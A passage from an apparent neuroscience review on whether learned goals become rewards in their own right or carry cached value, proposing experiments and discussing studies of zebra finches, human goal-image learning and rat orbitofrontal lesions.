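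Such a rule could be innate even though the goal is new, in which case each side would be partly right. The prefrontal cortex might make the comparison and send the result to the dopamine neurons. Alternatively, it might only predict that reaching the goal will bring approval, while innate circuits supply the reward. Participants in an experiment have had years of practice at following instructions and being praised for it, so the category "what I was asked to get" is familiar to them even if an image is completely new.

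Each arrangement would let someone change different parts separately. If the brain stores the goal apart from the values it has learned, erasing the goal should stop the person from learning anything more from the image, but they should still know the keys they have already learned. If the image's appeal depends on expected approval, that appeal should disappear when approval stops mattering to the person, even if they remember the goal perfectly.

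### Experiments that could separate the views

A learned goal could be attractive because it has a reward of its own, because it has a cached value, or because the learner predicts that it will lead to an innate reward. The table shows how these possibilities differ:

| Test | Own reward | Cached value | Prediction of innate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The innate reward loses its worth | Goal stays attractive | Goal stays attractive at first | Goal loses its appeal at once |
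| The goal keeps arriving with nothing after it | Goal stays attractive | Appeal fades | Appeal fades |
| The goal is added to a route that already leads to the innate reward | Route becomes more attractive | No change | No change |

In the last row, suppose a light comes one step before food worth 1. If the light has only a cached value, the route is worth 0.9 from that point, the same as an equally long route without a light. If the light also has its own reward of 0.9, the route is worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

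Parkinson and colleagues ran the test in the first row and ruled out a simple prediction of sugar. Kasdin and colleagues' study of zebra finches bears on the second row. The birds practised alone, with no food or company to follow a good attempt, yet dopamine tracked the quality of their singing. If a good match to the learned standard had only a cached value, the dopamine response should have faded over thousands of attempts. The finches are therefore the best evidence that a brain can compute reward from a learned standard, although the rule that a match is good seems to be innate.

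For human goals, the evidence is less direct. McDougle and colleagues' scans showed reward-like responses to new goal images but couldn't measure dopamine. Even a direct recording wouldn't be enough to show that the images had become rewards, because dopamine neurons also respond to an unexpected cue that predicts a reward. Researchers would need to check whether the response persisted when nothing followed the image, or whether dopamine dipped when approval was due. Molinaro and Collins gave all their participants course credit, and didn't test whether people would still learn from goal images once they had stopped caring about the credit or about following instructions.

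Another test is to change the route to a goal. If people have only learned which actions to take, they should have to start again, but if they have stored the goal, it can help them learn the new route. Molinaro and Collins's experiment with simple and complex rules comes close to this test, because participants saw the same goal images in later blocks but had to learn new keys. The time they took to collect a goal fell from 422 to 316 milliseconds, and their accuracy rose from 53 to 66 per cent. Both improved more when a simple rule identified the goals, so general practice doesn't fully explain the gains. But this test can't show whether the goal has a reward or a cached value, since people could learn a new route from either.

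Interventions in the brain could be more informative. Rigoli describes an experiment in which Burke and colleagues damaged the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. The results suggest that this region links a cue to the food it predicts, but that the cue's own appeal depends on something else. The brain can therefore separate wanting a cue as a means to food from wanting it for itself, but the experiment doesn't show whether the second kind of wanting comes from a reward or a cached value.

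By stimulating a dopamine pathway, researchers have influenced which song a young finch memorises. No one has yet been able to edit the memory afterwards, because its location is unknown.

A comparable experiment in people would briefly disrupt the prefrontal cortex after a goal appears and before its outcome. If that region holds the goal and the goal generates the reward, people should stop learning from goal images but keep learning from points and remember the keys they already know. So far, McDougle and colleagues have shown only a correlation between prefrontal activity and the later reward signals.
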